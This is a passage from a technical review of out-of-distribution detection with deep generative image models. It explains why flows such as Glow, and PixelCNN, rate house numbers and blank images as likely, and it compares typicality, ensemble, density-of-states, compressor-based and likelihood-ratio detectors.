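To test the idea, Kamkari and colleagues estimated the local intrinsic dimension that a flow implies around each image. A flow turns a list of numbers, z, into an image, so they counted the directions in which changing z noticeably changes the image. With a flow trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST digits had higher likelihoods than clothing but lower estimated dimensions. Together, the two measures clearly separated digits from clothing, even though the datasets overlapped on each measure alone.

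The dimension estimates are rough. Every direction in z changes the image at least slightly, so the count depends on a cut-off, which Kamkari and colleagues tuned on training data. For diffusion models, their estimator gives very different dimensions from established methods, although a detector only needs the dimensions to be in the right order. The larger gap is that dimension alone doesn't explain why the model puts a narrow peak of density at the house-number images rather than elsewhere. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues draw on studies of what the networks learn.

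### Networks learn to predict pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the layers of RealNVP and Glow, which shift and scale half of the input values at a time:

new value = (old value + t) × exp(s)

The network computes the shift t and the log-scale s from the unchanged half. The volume term in the likelihood is the sum of all the s values, so training favors a large s. But a large s also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and large values of z have a low density under the bell curve. The layer can avoid this penalty while keeping s large only if t almost cancels the old value, which requires predicting the other half of the image from the unchanged half.

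In the standard design, the visible and hidden pixels alternate like a checkerboard, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours. A pixel surrounded by black pixels is probably black, whether the picture shows a shoe or the digit 7. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the predictions of a small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST and found that it predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits as well as those of clothing. The scale s was largest in backgrounds and big patches of one colour. A RealNVP trained on ImageNet transformed celebrity portraits the same way as its training images, and gave the portraits a higher likelihood.

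Kirichenko and colleagues then made prediction from neighbours much harder by hiding the entire top or bottom half of an image at a time. The network's first layer predicted poorly, but the next two layers reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained only on clothing can't infer the top of a digit from its bottom, so the researchers concluded that the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the next layer could use it. Like prediction from neighbours, this encoding works on images the network wasn't trained on.

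So the network can fit unfamiliar images well because most of what it learned isn't specific to its training set. This explains why the divergence is small, which the entropy identity alone does not. It is also consistent with the low probability given to noise, where a pixel can't be predicted from its neighbours, and the high probability given to a grey square, where every pixel can be predicted from one.

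Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can be trained to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one. Ordinary training doesn't teach this separation because it only rewards likelihood on the training images. Any realistic model puts some probability on other images, and moving that probability from one kind of unfamiliar image to another doesn't change the training score. The network's design determines where it goes. Consistent with this, narrowing the small networks that compute s and t made flows trained on FashionMNIST better at detecting digits.

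*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) cites a similar result by Schirrmeister and colleagues. Glow normally uses convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image and so favour local patterns. Replacing them with layers that connect every pixel to every other improved detection on the problematic pairs of datasets but made the model's likelihoods worse.

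Kirichenko and colleagues examined only flows of this type. The mechanism probably applies to PixelCNN, which also predicts each pixel from nearby pixels. It remains a hypothesis for VAEs and diffusion models.

### A single peak for data with several clusters

The distribution chosen for z, known as the prior, also matters. It is usually a single bell curve, while the data may fall into separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that a smooth, reversible mapping can stretch the bell curve but can't split it into separate pieces. Some density must therefore remain between the clusters, where there is no data.

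They showed this in two dimensions with a small flow that had a single-peaked prior and was trained on two separate clusters. The average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the training data and only slightly lower, −4.87, for points in the gap between the clusters. With a two-peaked prior, the average for the gap fell to −40.11. The single-peaked model still gave the training data a higher average likelihood than the gap, so this example shows a model placing too much density in the gap rather than a full reversal of the scores.

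Kamoi and Kobayashi trained Glow only on images of trousers and sneakers and assigned each kind of clothing to its own peak. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 with one peak to 2,680 with two, enough that the model rated the digits less likely than the clothing. A VAE showed the same improvement.

But a control experiment is evidence against the clusters being the main cause. The researchers trained a single-peaked Glow on sneakers alone, so there was no second cluster and no gap to bridge. Digits still scored 1,595, far below the 2,680 they scored under the two-peaked model. Separating the peaks seems to push unfamiliar images out of the high-density region for some additional reason. The method also had little effect on Glow trained on CIFAR-10, even after the researchers picked out clusters of similar images.

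Kamoi and Kobayashi's analysis exposes a weakness in the variance formula. Its second-order expansion treats the whole model as a single Gaussian. But data made of several tight clusters can have a large overall variance, and images completely unlike the data can lie near its average.

### Density depends on the units

All the explanations so far take the density over pixel values for granted. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question that choice. A density is an amount of probability per unit of length, area or volume. If a reversible function f re-expresses the data, the density changes by the local amount of stretching:

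density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

Suppose, for example, that a workshop cuts wooden cubes whose side length x lies between 0 and 1 metre, with probability density 2x. A clerk can record each cube's side length, the area of one face or its volume. Each record contains the same information, because any one of the three determines the others.

| What the clerk records | Density for a 0.2 m cube | Density for a 0.9 m cube | Which looks stranger |
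|---|---|---|---|
| Side, x | 0.4 | 1.8 | the small cube |
| Face area, x² | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Volume, x³ | 3.33 | 0.74 | the large cube |

Every density in the table is exact, but a detector that flags low densities would produce three different results for the same two cubes.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any density that is positive everywhere, one can choose a reversible re-expression of the inputs that gives them nearly any desired ranking by density. In two or more dimensions, a re-expression can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

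In another of their examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of near-black spread over 1,000 units of colour space. About one pixel in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, with each of these two colours falling within a single unit. The white pixels stand out visually, but their density is about 0.001, the same as that of the black pixels. A perfect density model would flag only the dark grey pixels, which are hard to see.

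The argument proves that a correct density doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking, but it explains the experiments less well. All those image models used ordinary pixel values, and the argument doesn't predict that plain images in particular should score as ordinary in those units. PixelCNN showed the same reversal, but the argument doesn't directly apply to it. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to 256 separate pixel values, and relabelling separate values doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh note that discrete data also involves arbitrary choices, such as how to divide a text into tokens.

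### Perhaps the model is just wrong

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high probabilities to estimation error. They argue that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, even in infinitely many samples. If so, the true density there is zero, and a perfect model would detect every house number. Changing units would not make that density positive, because zero divided by any stretching factor is still zero.

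A small error in a model's probabilities can rank strange images as more ordinary than ordinary ones. Suppose there are 1,000,000 ordinary images, each with a true probability of one in a million, and 10,000 strange images with a true probability of zero. If a model moves 1% of the probability to the strange images and divides it equally, each strange image has a probability of 0.000001 and each ordinary one has 0.00000099. Every strange image now scores as more ordinary than every ordinary one, although strange images make up only 1% of what the model generates. The average negative log-likelihood of ordinary images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256 in natural-log units. With 100 strange images, an error of 0.01% is enough to reverse the ranking, and the average rises to 13.8156.

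An error of that size would go unnoticed. On CIFAR-10, the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained scored 3.46 bits per dimension and the larger original Glow scored 3.35, a difference of more than 300 bits per image between two respectable models. A model can therefore generate convincing images and still be a bad detector. The example works only if there are far fewer strange images than ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues consider this plausible because many more combinations of pixels make a textured picture than a smooth one.

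Further support comes from training experiments. Kirichenko and colleagues lowered a flow's density on chosen unfamiliar images by directly penalising that density during training. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++ and found that the likelihood of ordinary images could stay high. Good models without the reversal therefore exist, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

The argument depends on the two kinds of image never overlapping, which Zhang and colleagues admit cannot be tested. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the faintest Gaussian noise to the photographs would make the density positive everywhere. That is true, but the density at house numbers would be minute unless some photograph is almost identical to one. A perfect model would still rank house numbers as very strange when density is measured in pixel units.

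Zhang and colleagues also try to show that assuming an overlap has implausible consequences. They treated an existing Glow model as the true source of the data and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fit less well, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it detected celebrity portraits slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. They find it odd that a wrong model should beat the right one. This is less odd given that the best possible score is a ratio of two densities, because an error in the estimated density of ordinary data can by chance have a similar effect to including the other density.

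Kamkari and colleagues agree that photographs and house numbers don't overlap, but they don't accept that poor fit explains the high likelihoods. Their models also gave some unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than images the models had generated themselves. Since a model fits its own samples perfectly by definition, this proves that a reversal can occur without any misfit between a model and its ordinary data. The model could still be wrong about real clothing, because if the true distribution of clothing images has no density at the digits, any density the model assigns there is an error. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) also doubt that a failed likelihood test proves a model is bad, since another test based on a generative model succeeded.

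### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these explanations are compatible. The entropy identity holds whatever the cause, and the variance formula is a special case of it for a model shaped like a single Gaussian. A source can have low entropy because its data lie in thin, low-dimensional regions. Learned pixel correlations explain why the divergence stays small enough for the entropy to dominate. The argument about units also fits, because changing the units changes the entropy of continuous data but not the divergence, since both densities in the ratio q(x)/p(x) are scaled by the same factor. A change of units would therefore alter the 4,300-bit advantage that the house numbers get from lower entropy, but not the 1,020 extra bits from the divergence.

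The main disagreement is about what a perfect model would do. It would detect every image of a house number if the true distribution of photographs included none. But if the distribution includes even a few, a perfect model could still rank them as ordinary, and better training wouldn't help. Nobody has a perfect model of photographs, and experiments that treat a trained flow as the true distribution can't settle the question, because a flow gives every image a positive density.

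The reversal persists in flow-matching models from 2026, although the estimation-error view might seem to imply that it will fade as models improve. The reason may be that the error is so small. If a model wrongly assigns images of house numbers a total probability of around 10^−307, correcting this would improve the likelihood of ordinary images by far too little to measure, so training that rewards only that likelihood provides practically no signal to correct it.

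## Does testing for typicality solve the problem?

Ordinary training does little to stop a generative model from assigning high likelihood to plain, unfamiliar images. Several researchers therefore kept the models and changed the detector to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Their argument is based on the typical set.

### The most probable point is not a typical one

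The typical set of a distribution is the region where nearly all of its samples fall. Information theory defines it through likelihood. Let H be the entropy of a distribution p, which is the average of −log p(x) over its samples. A group of N inputs belongs to the typical set, with tolerance ε, if

H − ε ≤ (1/N) Σ −log p(xₙ) ≤ H + ε

The definition sets an upper and a lower limit on probability, so an input can fall outside the typical set by being too probable. For large N, the set contains more than 1 − ε of the total probability. N can be as small as 1 if each input consists of many independent values, because its log-likelihood is then a sum of many terms.

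A sample from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is a list of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, the sample's negative log-likelihood is half the sum of the squares of these numbers, ½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀₀²). Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so half the sum has mean 500 and variance 500, or a standard deviation of about 22.4.

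| Input | Half the squared length | Distance from 500 in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary sample | about 500 | usually under 2 |
| All zeros | 0 | 22.4 below |
| A sample shrunk to half size | about 125 | 16.8 below |
| A sample enlarged to double size | about 2,000 | 67 above |

A one-sided detector with its threshold three standard deviations above the mean, at 567, flags only the enlarged sample. It rates the zeros and the shrunken sample as less anomalous than any real sample. A two-sided detector that flags any input whose score differs from the mean of 500 by more than 67 catches all three.

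Few samples fall near the centre because so little of the volume is there. Halving the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions divides its volume by 2^1,000, or about 10^301. The density at half the usual distance from the centre is higher, but only by a factor of about 10^163. Fewer than one sample in 10^138 lands that close. Almost all samples lie in a thin shell about √1,000, or 31.6, from the centre.

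In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjecture that image models behave the same way. If so, images of house numbers would lie near the peak of the CIFAR-10 model's density but outside its typical set, which would explain why the model never generates them.

### A test for batches of images

Nobody can write down the typical set of a neural network, so Nalisnick and colleagues test for membership with likelihoods alone:

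1. Average −log p(x) over the training images. This estimates the entropy H.
2. From ordinary images kept out of training, draw 50 batches of M images at random, with replacement.
3. For each batch, compute the gap between its average −log p(x) and H, ignoring the sign.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these gaps. With only 50 batches, this is practically the largest gap.
5. In use, compute the gap for each new batch of M images, and flag the whole batch if the gap exceeds the threshold.

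Averaging helps because it shrinks random differences between images by a factor of √M, while a shift that affects every image in the batch stays the same size. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. The test also flagged 0% to 5% of ordinary batches. NotMNIST is a collection of letters in many typefaces.

| Model and training data | Tested on | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
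|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
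| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37 | 94 | 96 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 |

With ten images at a time, the test almost always catches the two reversals that started this line of research, CIFAR-10 against SVHN and FashionMNIST against MNIST. An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did about as well, flagging 44% of pairs of SVHN images, so most of the benefit comes from checking for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, rather than from the details of the procedure.

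Larger batches don't help if the average likelihoods match. PixelCNN gave letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged 1% of letter batches at every size. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even at 150 images each. It failed most clearly with a Glow trained on CelebA portraits. CIFAR-10 photographs came closer to the average training likelihood than new portraits did, so any threshold that flagged the photographs would have flagged the portraits too.

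### One image at a time

A runtime monitor usually has to judge a single input, and batches are useful only if all the inputs in a batch come from the same source. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the test gets noticeably worse as the batch shrinks to one. They also prove a bound that shows why. For a model q of ordinary data p, the probability that a group of s ordinary inputs falls outside a band of half-width ε around the entropy is at most

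(D(p‖q)² + Var[log q(x)] / s) / ε²

Training reduces the divergence D but does not directly reduce the variance. For a single input, s is 1, so the full variance applies. If the variance is large, the band must be wide to avoid false alarms, and more of the strange inputs fall inside it.

The Gaussian example is misleading here because its scores vary so little. The likelihoods of photographs vary more, because photographs range from plain skies to dense foliage. Serrà and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.083 for house numbers with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. If the scores of both datasets follow bell curves of equal width, the average score for house numbers is about 2 standard deviations below the average for photographs, compared with nearly 17 for the shrunken sample. Under that assumption, a two-sided test with a 1% false positive rate should catch about 27% of single house numbers,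 58% of pairs and practically all batches of ten. The measured rates for a different Glow model were 42% for pairs and 100% for batches of ten.

The same assumption predicts the AUROC of a two-sided test. A strange input is further from the ordinary average than an ordinary one when the sum and the difference of their two deviations have the same sign. For equally wide bell curves these are independent, so a one-sided AUROC of a becomes a² + (1 − a)². Serrà and colleagues ran such a two-sided test on single images, which allows a comparison:

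| Images scored by Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | One-sided | Two-sided, predicted | Two-sided, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.024 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.513 | 0.576 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.529 | 0.458 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.524 | 0.689 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Uniform random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

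The two-sided test fixes the lowest scores, where the prediction is also close, but it can worsen those in the middle. A moderately high likelihood now counts as evidence of strangeness, so some ordinary images move up the ranking while the unfamiliar ones do not. The mismatches with the prediction probably arise because some datasets are more spread out than others. Traffic signs seem to vary more than CIFAR-10 photographs, which puts more of them far from the average. Faces seem to vary less, and their AUROC falls from slightly above chance to 0.458, which means the detector now tends to rate celebrity portraits as more typical than the CIFAR-10 images the model was trained on.

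### Strange inputs with ordinary likelihoods

Half the squared length of a list of 1,000 ones is 500, which is the centre of the typical range, yet no sample from the Gaussian would look anything like this list. A batch of a hundred such lists also has a gap of zero. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, their test detects any source other than the model unless that source's typical set lies inside the model's, as it does for a source that produces only this list.

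The typicality test can miss unusual inputs to image models in the same way. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain this by splitting the average score into the entropy of the incoming data and its divergence from the model. The test compares the total with the entropy of the training data, so a source with lower entropy can pass if its higher divergence makes up the difference.

Kim and Yoon's noise experiment shows how easily this can happen. Clean house numbers score below CIFAR-10 photographs, and adding faint noise pushes them above. At some noise level, their average score must equal that of the photographs. The random blocks that Serrà and colleagues tested go from above the ordinary range to below it as they become plainer. In both cases the typicality gap shrinks to about zero partway and then grows again. A two-sided test therefore replaces a score that falls below normal with one that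 dips in the middle, and it doesn't flag the inputs in the dip.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost any score that reduces an input to one number, some other source produces inputs with exactly the same distribution of scores. Their example starts with a two-dimensional Gaussian, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. They move every sample onto one diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. This gives a different distribution, but likelihood can't separate the two even with a perfect model. The typicality gap can't either, because it is computed from the likelihood.

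Typicality tests also depend on the units used to record the data, because densities do. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, calculated how the scores of 20 CIFAR-10 images would change if the same colours were recorded as hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. The changes ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, a spread larger than the 1.075 bits that separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. An equal change for every image would cancel out, because the entropy estimate would shift by the same amount, but changes this uneven could move an image into or out of the typical range. Dauncey and colleagues propose a score that doesn't depend on the colour format, based on how strongly an input would change the model's parameters. It beat the typicality test for most combinations of model and data.

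### Does typicality explain the reversal?

Zhang and colleagues accept that the test can help, but they attribute the reversal to estimation error and call the choice of the typical set arbitrary. Suppose a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Yet the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads, so it leaves out the run of 100. Replacing one of those sequences with the run of 100 heads gives a set of the same size that holds slightly more probability. The typical set is usually justified as a small set that holds nearly all the probability, and that justification supports the new set more strongly.

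The example shows that probability alone doesn't make 100 heads suspicious. Anyone who saw them would still rightly suspect a faulty coin, because a faulty coin often produces such runs and hardly ever produces a particular mixed sequence. This suspicion depends on a guess about what else could have produced the data. A typicality test depends on a similar guess when it treats very probable images as strange. That guess is good if blank frames from broken cameras are common, but the typical set provides no evidence that they are.

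Trained models also appear to put their own training images outside their typical sets. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) examined the 3,072 numbers, z, into which Glow converts each image. For a bell curve in that many dimensions, the typical set is a shell about 55.4 from the centre. Their Glow placed CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images at average distances between 42 and 54, all closer to the centre than the shell. A detector based on distance from the shell had an AUROC of 0.744 for SVHN, but only 0.229 for CelebA and 0.123 for ImageNet.

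*Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) reports a similar mismatch in generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. Its typicality test used a tolerance that 95% of batches of 50 generated images would meet. The training images fell outside this tolerance for every GAN tested, and SVHN images were sometimes closer to the typical set than the training images.

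In theory, H in the batch test is the entropy of the model, which can be estimated from images the model generates. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this with Glow trained on FashionMNIST, and the test caught no batches of NotMNIST letters at M = 10 or 25. When they estimated H from the training images instead, it caught 69% and 100% respectively. The version that works therefore compares the likelihoods of new images with those of real training images, regardless of what the model would generate. This also fits the view of Zhang and colleagues that the test corrects for a known error. If a model gives some unfamiliar images too much probability, their likelihoods will be far from the training average.

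Defenders of typicality cite experimental results in reply. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same difference between typical and high-density regions and derives a test that does well in its experiments. The test transforms ordinary inputs into white noise, which has no pattern, and flags any input that still has a pattern after the transformation. Such a test could catch the list of 1,000 ones. But detecting anomalies doesn't show what causes the misleading scores, since a correction for estimation error would succeed too. The dispute matters mainly because it affects what to expect of better models. If the error is in the model, a good enough model would make the test unnecessary.

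### Penalising disagreement between models

Choi and colleagues tried to correct the error by penalising images on which separately trained models disagree. Written as an anomaly score, their formula is

score(x) = average of −log p(x) + variance of log p(x)

with both taken across the models. The name WAIC comes from the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, a statistical estimate of how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data.

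With five Glows trained on CIFAR-10 instead of one, the AUROC rose from 0.075 to 1.000 for SVHN and from 0.756 to 0.997 for CelebA. These results puzzled Choi and colleagues, because in a simulation with Gaussians the new score was still lowest at the centre, like plain likelihood, so it shouldn't detect inputs that are too probable. They suggest the score worked because the models disagreed more about unfamiliar images.

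Other groups haven't reproduced the success. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five Glows, and the house numbers still scored as ordinary as CIFAR-10 or more so. Matching the original training algorithm and stopping rule made no difference. Morningstar and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.143, and the flow-matching ensemble of Bomatter and colleagues also stayed below 0.5.

The formula may make the results fragile, because it adds a variance to a quantity that isn't squared. In the scores that Nalisnick and colleagues first published, house numbers have an advantage of about 2,290 natural-log units per image. If the models agree perfectly on ordinary images, a standard deviation of about 48 units in their scores for a house number, less than 1% of the total score, is enough to cancel that advantage. If the scores were expressed per dimension, the standard deviation would have to be about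 half the total score. Small differences in training or bookkeeping could therefore decide the outcome, although nobody has shown that they caused these failures.

### Several measurements at once

A list of 1,000 ones has an ordinary length, but its largest entry is 1, while the largest entry in a real sample is usually a little above 3. A detector that recorded both the length and the largest entry would catch it. Morningstar and colleagues build their method, density of states estimation, on this idea. In physics, the density of states counts how many configurations of a system have a given value of some quantity, such as energy. The detector estimates how often each value of a statistic occurs among ordinary inputs, whether the value is high or low.

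For Glow, the method records three statistics for each training image: the log-likelihood and its two parts, the density of z and the volume term. It then fits a smoothed histogram to each statistic. The anomaly score of a new image is the sum of the negative log densities of its three values, so a rare value raises the score whether it is high or low. Another version replaces the histograms with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training values of all three statistics together. Both versions work on single images and need no labels or examples of strange inputs.

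The table compares AUROCs for the same trained Glows, using the version with the support vector machine.

| Trained on | Tested on | Likelihood | Two-sided | Ensemble | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.143 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.928 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.870 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
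| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.523 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.949 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.802 | 0.962 |

The biggest gain over the two-sided test is for CIFAR-10 photographs scored by the CelebA model, where the batch test failed completely. Nalisnick and colleagues had seen that failure as a fundamental limitation of these likelihoods. Morningstar and colleagues showed that the photographs match the portraits only in total likelihood. The density of z and the volume term are both unusual for the photographs, but the differences cancel when Glow adds the two terms. Recording the terms separately makes the photographs easy to detect.

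Other researchers have applied the same idea to different statistics. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2023), in *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching*, add 20 levels of noise to an input and measure how steeply the log-likelihood changes at each level. They fit a density model to the 20 measurements from ordinary data, so an unusual combination of measurements counts as an anomaly. Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *Forte*, suspect that earlier detectors failed partly because their models described pixels rather than content. They estimate typicality from features of networks trained without labels, and report better results than other unsupervised methods on difficult benchmarks.

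Which strange inputs a detector misses depends on the statistics it uses. Blank images and house numbers are easy to catch once a detector treats very low scores as suspicious. An upside-down truck is obvious to a person, but Glow's three statistics are nearly the same for it as for an upright one, so no threshold on those statistics, one-sided or two-sided, can separate the two well.

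## Does correcting for input complexity solve the problem?

A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a high likelihood largely because they are simple images. A detector can allow for this by measuring how simple each input is and adjusting the score to match. Serrà and colleagues do so with an ordinary image compressor:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x) / D

Here p(x) is the model's likelihood, L(x) is the size in bits of the losslessly compressed image, and D is the number of values in the original image. Both terms are in bits per dimension. S is high when the model needs many bits for an image that compresses well.

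### A compressor is also a probability model

No lossless compressor can give every image a small file. Kraft's inequality says that the sum of 2^−L(x) over all possible images can't exceed 1, as long as the program can tell where one file ends and the next begins. The numbers 2^−L(x) therefore behave like probabilities, and the compressor acts as a generative model p₀ with p₀(x) = 2^−L(x). Replacing L(x) with −log₂ p₀(x) gives

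S(x) = (1/D) log₂ [p₀(x) / p(x)]

The corrected score is a likelihood ratio. The best possible score divides an input's density under the strange source by its density under the ordinary one. The strange source is unknown, so the corrected score uses a general-purpose compressor in its place.

Four invented inputs show the effect, in bits per dimension:

| Input | Cost under the model | Compressed size | Corrected score |
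|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| House number | 2.4 | 3.1 | −0.7 |
| Blank image | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Random noise | 12.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Plain likelihood ranks the blank image as the most ordinary and the house number as more ordinary than the photograph. The corrected score is lowest for the photograph, and a threshold of −0.9 flags the other three images. The blank image is flagged because the compressor needs even fewer bits to encode it than the model does.

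For CIFAR-10 models and a modern compressor called FLIF, Serrà and colleagues report these corrected AUROCs:

| Images | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.931 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.863 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.736 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.716 | 0.589 |
| Uniform random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
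| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.618 | 0.514 |

With Glow, the correction raises the AUROC from 0.024 to 1.000 for constant images and from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers, and keeps it at 1.000 for noise. The score now rises for images that are too simple as well as those that are too complex. The correction helps much less with photographs of unfamiliar things. With the correction, PixelCNN++ barely separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, and its AUROC for TinyImageNet drops from 0.642 to 0.589.

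The last row shows that the scores in the Glow column are too high. Serrà and colleagues compared every dataset with the images used to train the model, and by that standard even new CIFAR-10 photographs look somewhat strange. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by using ordinary images kept out of training. Its scores with Glow and PNG compression were 0.754 for SVHN and 0.573 for CIFAR-100, compared with Serrà and colleagues' 0.787 and 0.683.

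### The choice of compressor

Serrà and colleagues describe their score as parameter-free, but the choice of compressor is in effect a parameter. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, JPEG2000 was the best of the three on SVHN and TinyImageNet but the worst on CelebA, so an engineer without examples of the strange inputs has no sure way to choose a compressor.

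They also found that larger Glow models did better. The AUROC for SVHN was 0.765 with the smallest, 0.783 with the next and 0.950 with the largest. They say they used PNG for all three, but their comparison of compressors lists 0.787 for the largest Glow with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF. The jump to 0.950 may therefore come from a change of compressor.

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, report the average cost of three test sets under a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 and under several compressors. Subtracting one from the other gives average corrected scores:

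| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost under PixelCNN | 3.12 | 2.13 | 3.33 |
| Corrected with FLIF | −1.07 | −0.80 | −1.11 |
| Corrected with WebP | −1.49 | −0.91 | −1.35 |
| Corrected with JPEG2000 | −2.44 | −1.97 | −2.37 |
| Corrected with PNG | −2.75 | −3.55 | −3.29 |

With PNG as the complexity measure, house numbers and faces both score as more ordinary than CIFAR-10 photographs. Other groups got a better result for house numbers with PNG, possibly because PNG encoders differ in their settings.

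Every corrected score in the table is negative, so the threshold has to come from the scores of ordinary images rather than being set at zero. Serrà and colleagues suggest zero as a natural threshold because a positive score means that the compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the model does, which they expect for unfamiliar images. But a model trained only on CIFAR-10 needs fewer bits for an average house-number image than any of these compressors, so a threshold of zero would miss it.

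### Using a second generative model as the reference

The reference in the ratio can also be a trained model. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an input consists of a background, such as the black area around a garment, and meaningful content, and that the two are independent. The log-likelihood is then the sum of a background term and a content term, and a second model that captures only the background can cancel the background term.

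They copy the training data and give each pixel a fixed probability, usually between 10% and 20%, of being replaced by a different random value. They then train the background model, which has the same design as the original, on the damaged copies, sometimes with a penalty on large weights. The damage spoils the garments' shapes but leaves general statistics, such as how much of an image is black. The anomaly score is the background model's log-likelihood minus the original model's.

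When Ren and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood. Their likelihood ratio raised the AUROC for MNIST from 0.089 to 0.994. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.095 to 0.930. The method needs some real or simulated examples of strange inputs to set the damage rate. In these tests, they used letters from NotMNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images.

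"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" also tested its method on DNA, where genetic distance provides a measure of strangeness that doesn't depend on the detector. It trained a model on short sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on how many of a sequence's letters were G or C, which is a poor indicator of whether the bacterium is new. Using the likelihood ratio reduced this dependence and raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. Classes genetically further from the training bacteria were generally easier to detect, with a correlation of 0.57 between distance and AUROC. The anomaly score therefore doesn't seem to fall as inputs become stranger here, although the test covers only bacteria and includes no equivalent of a blank image.

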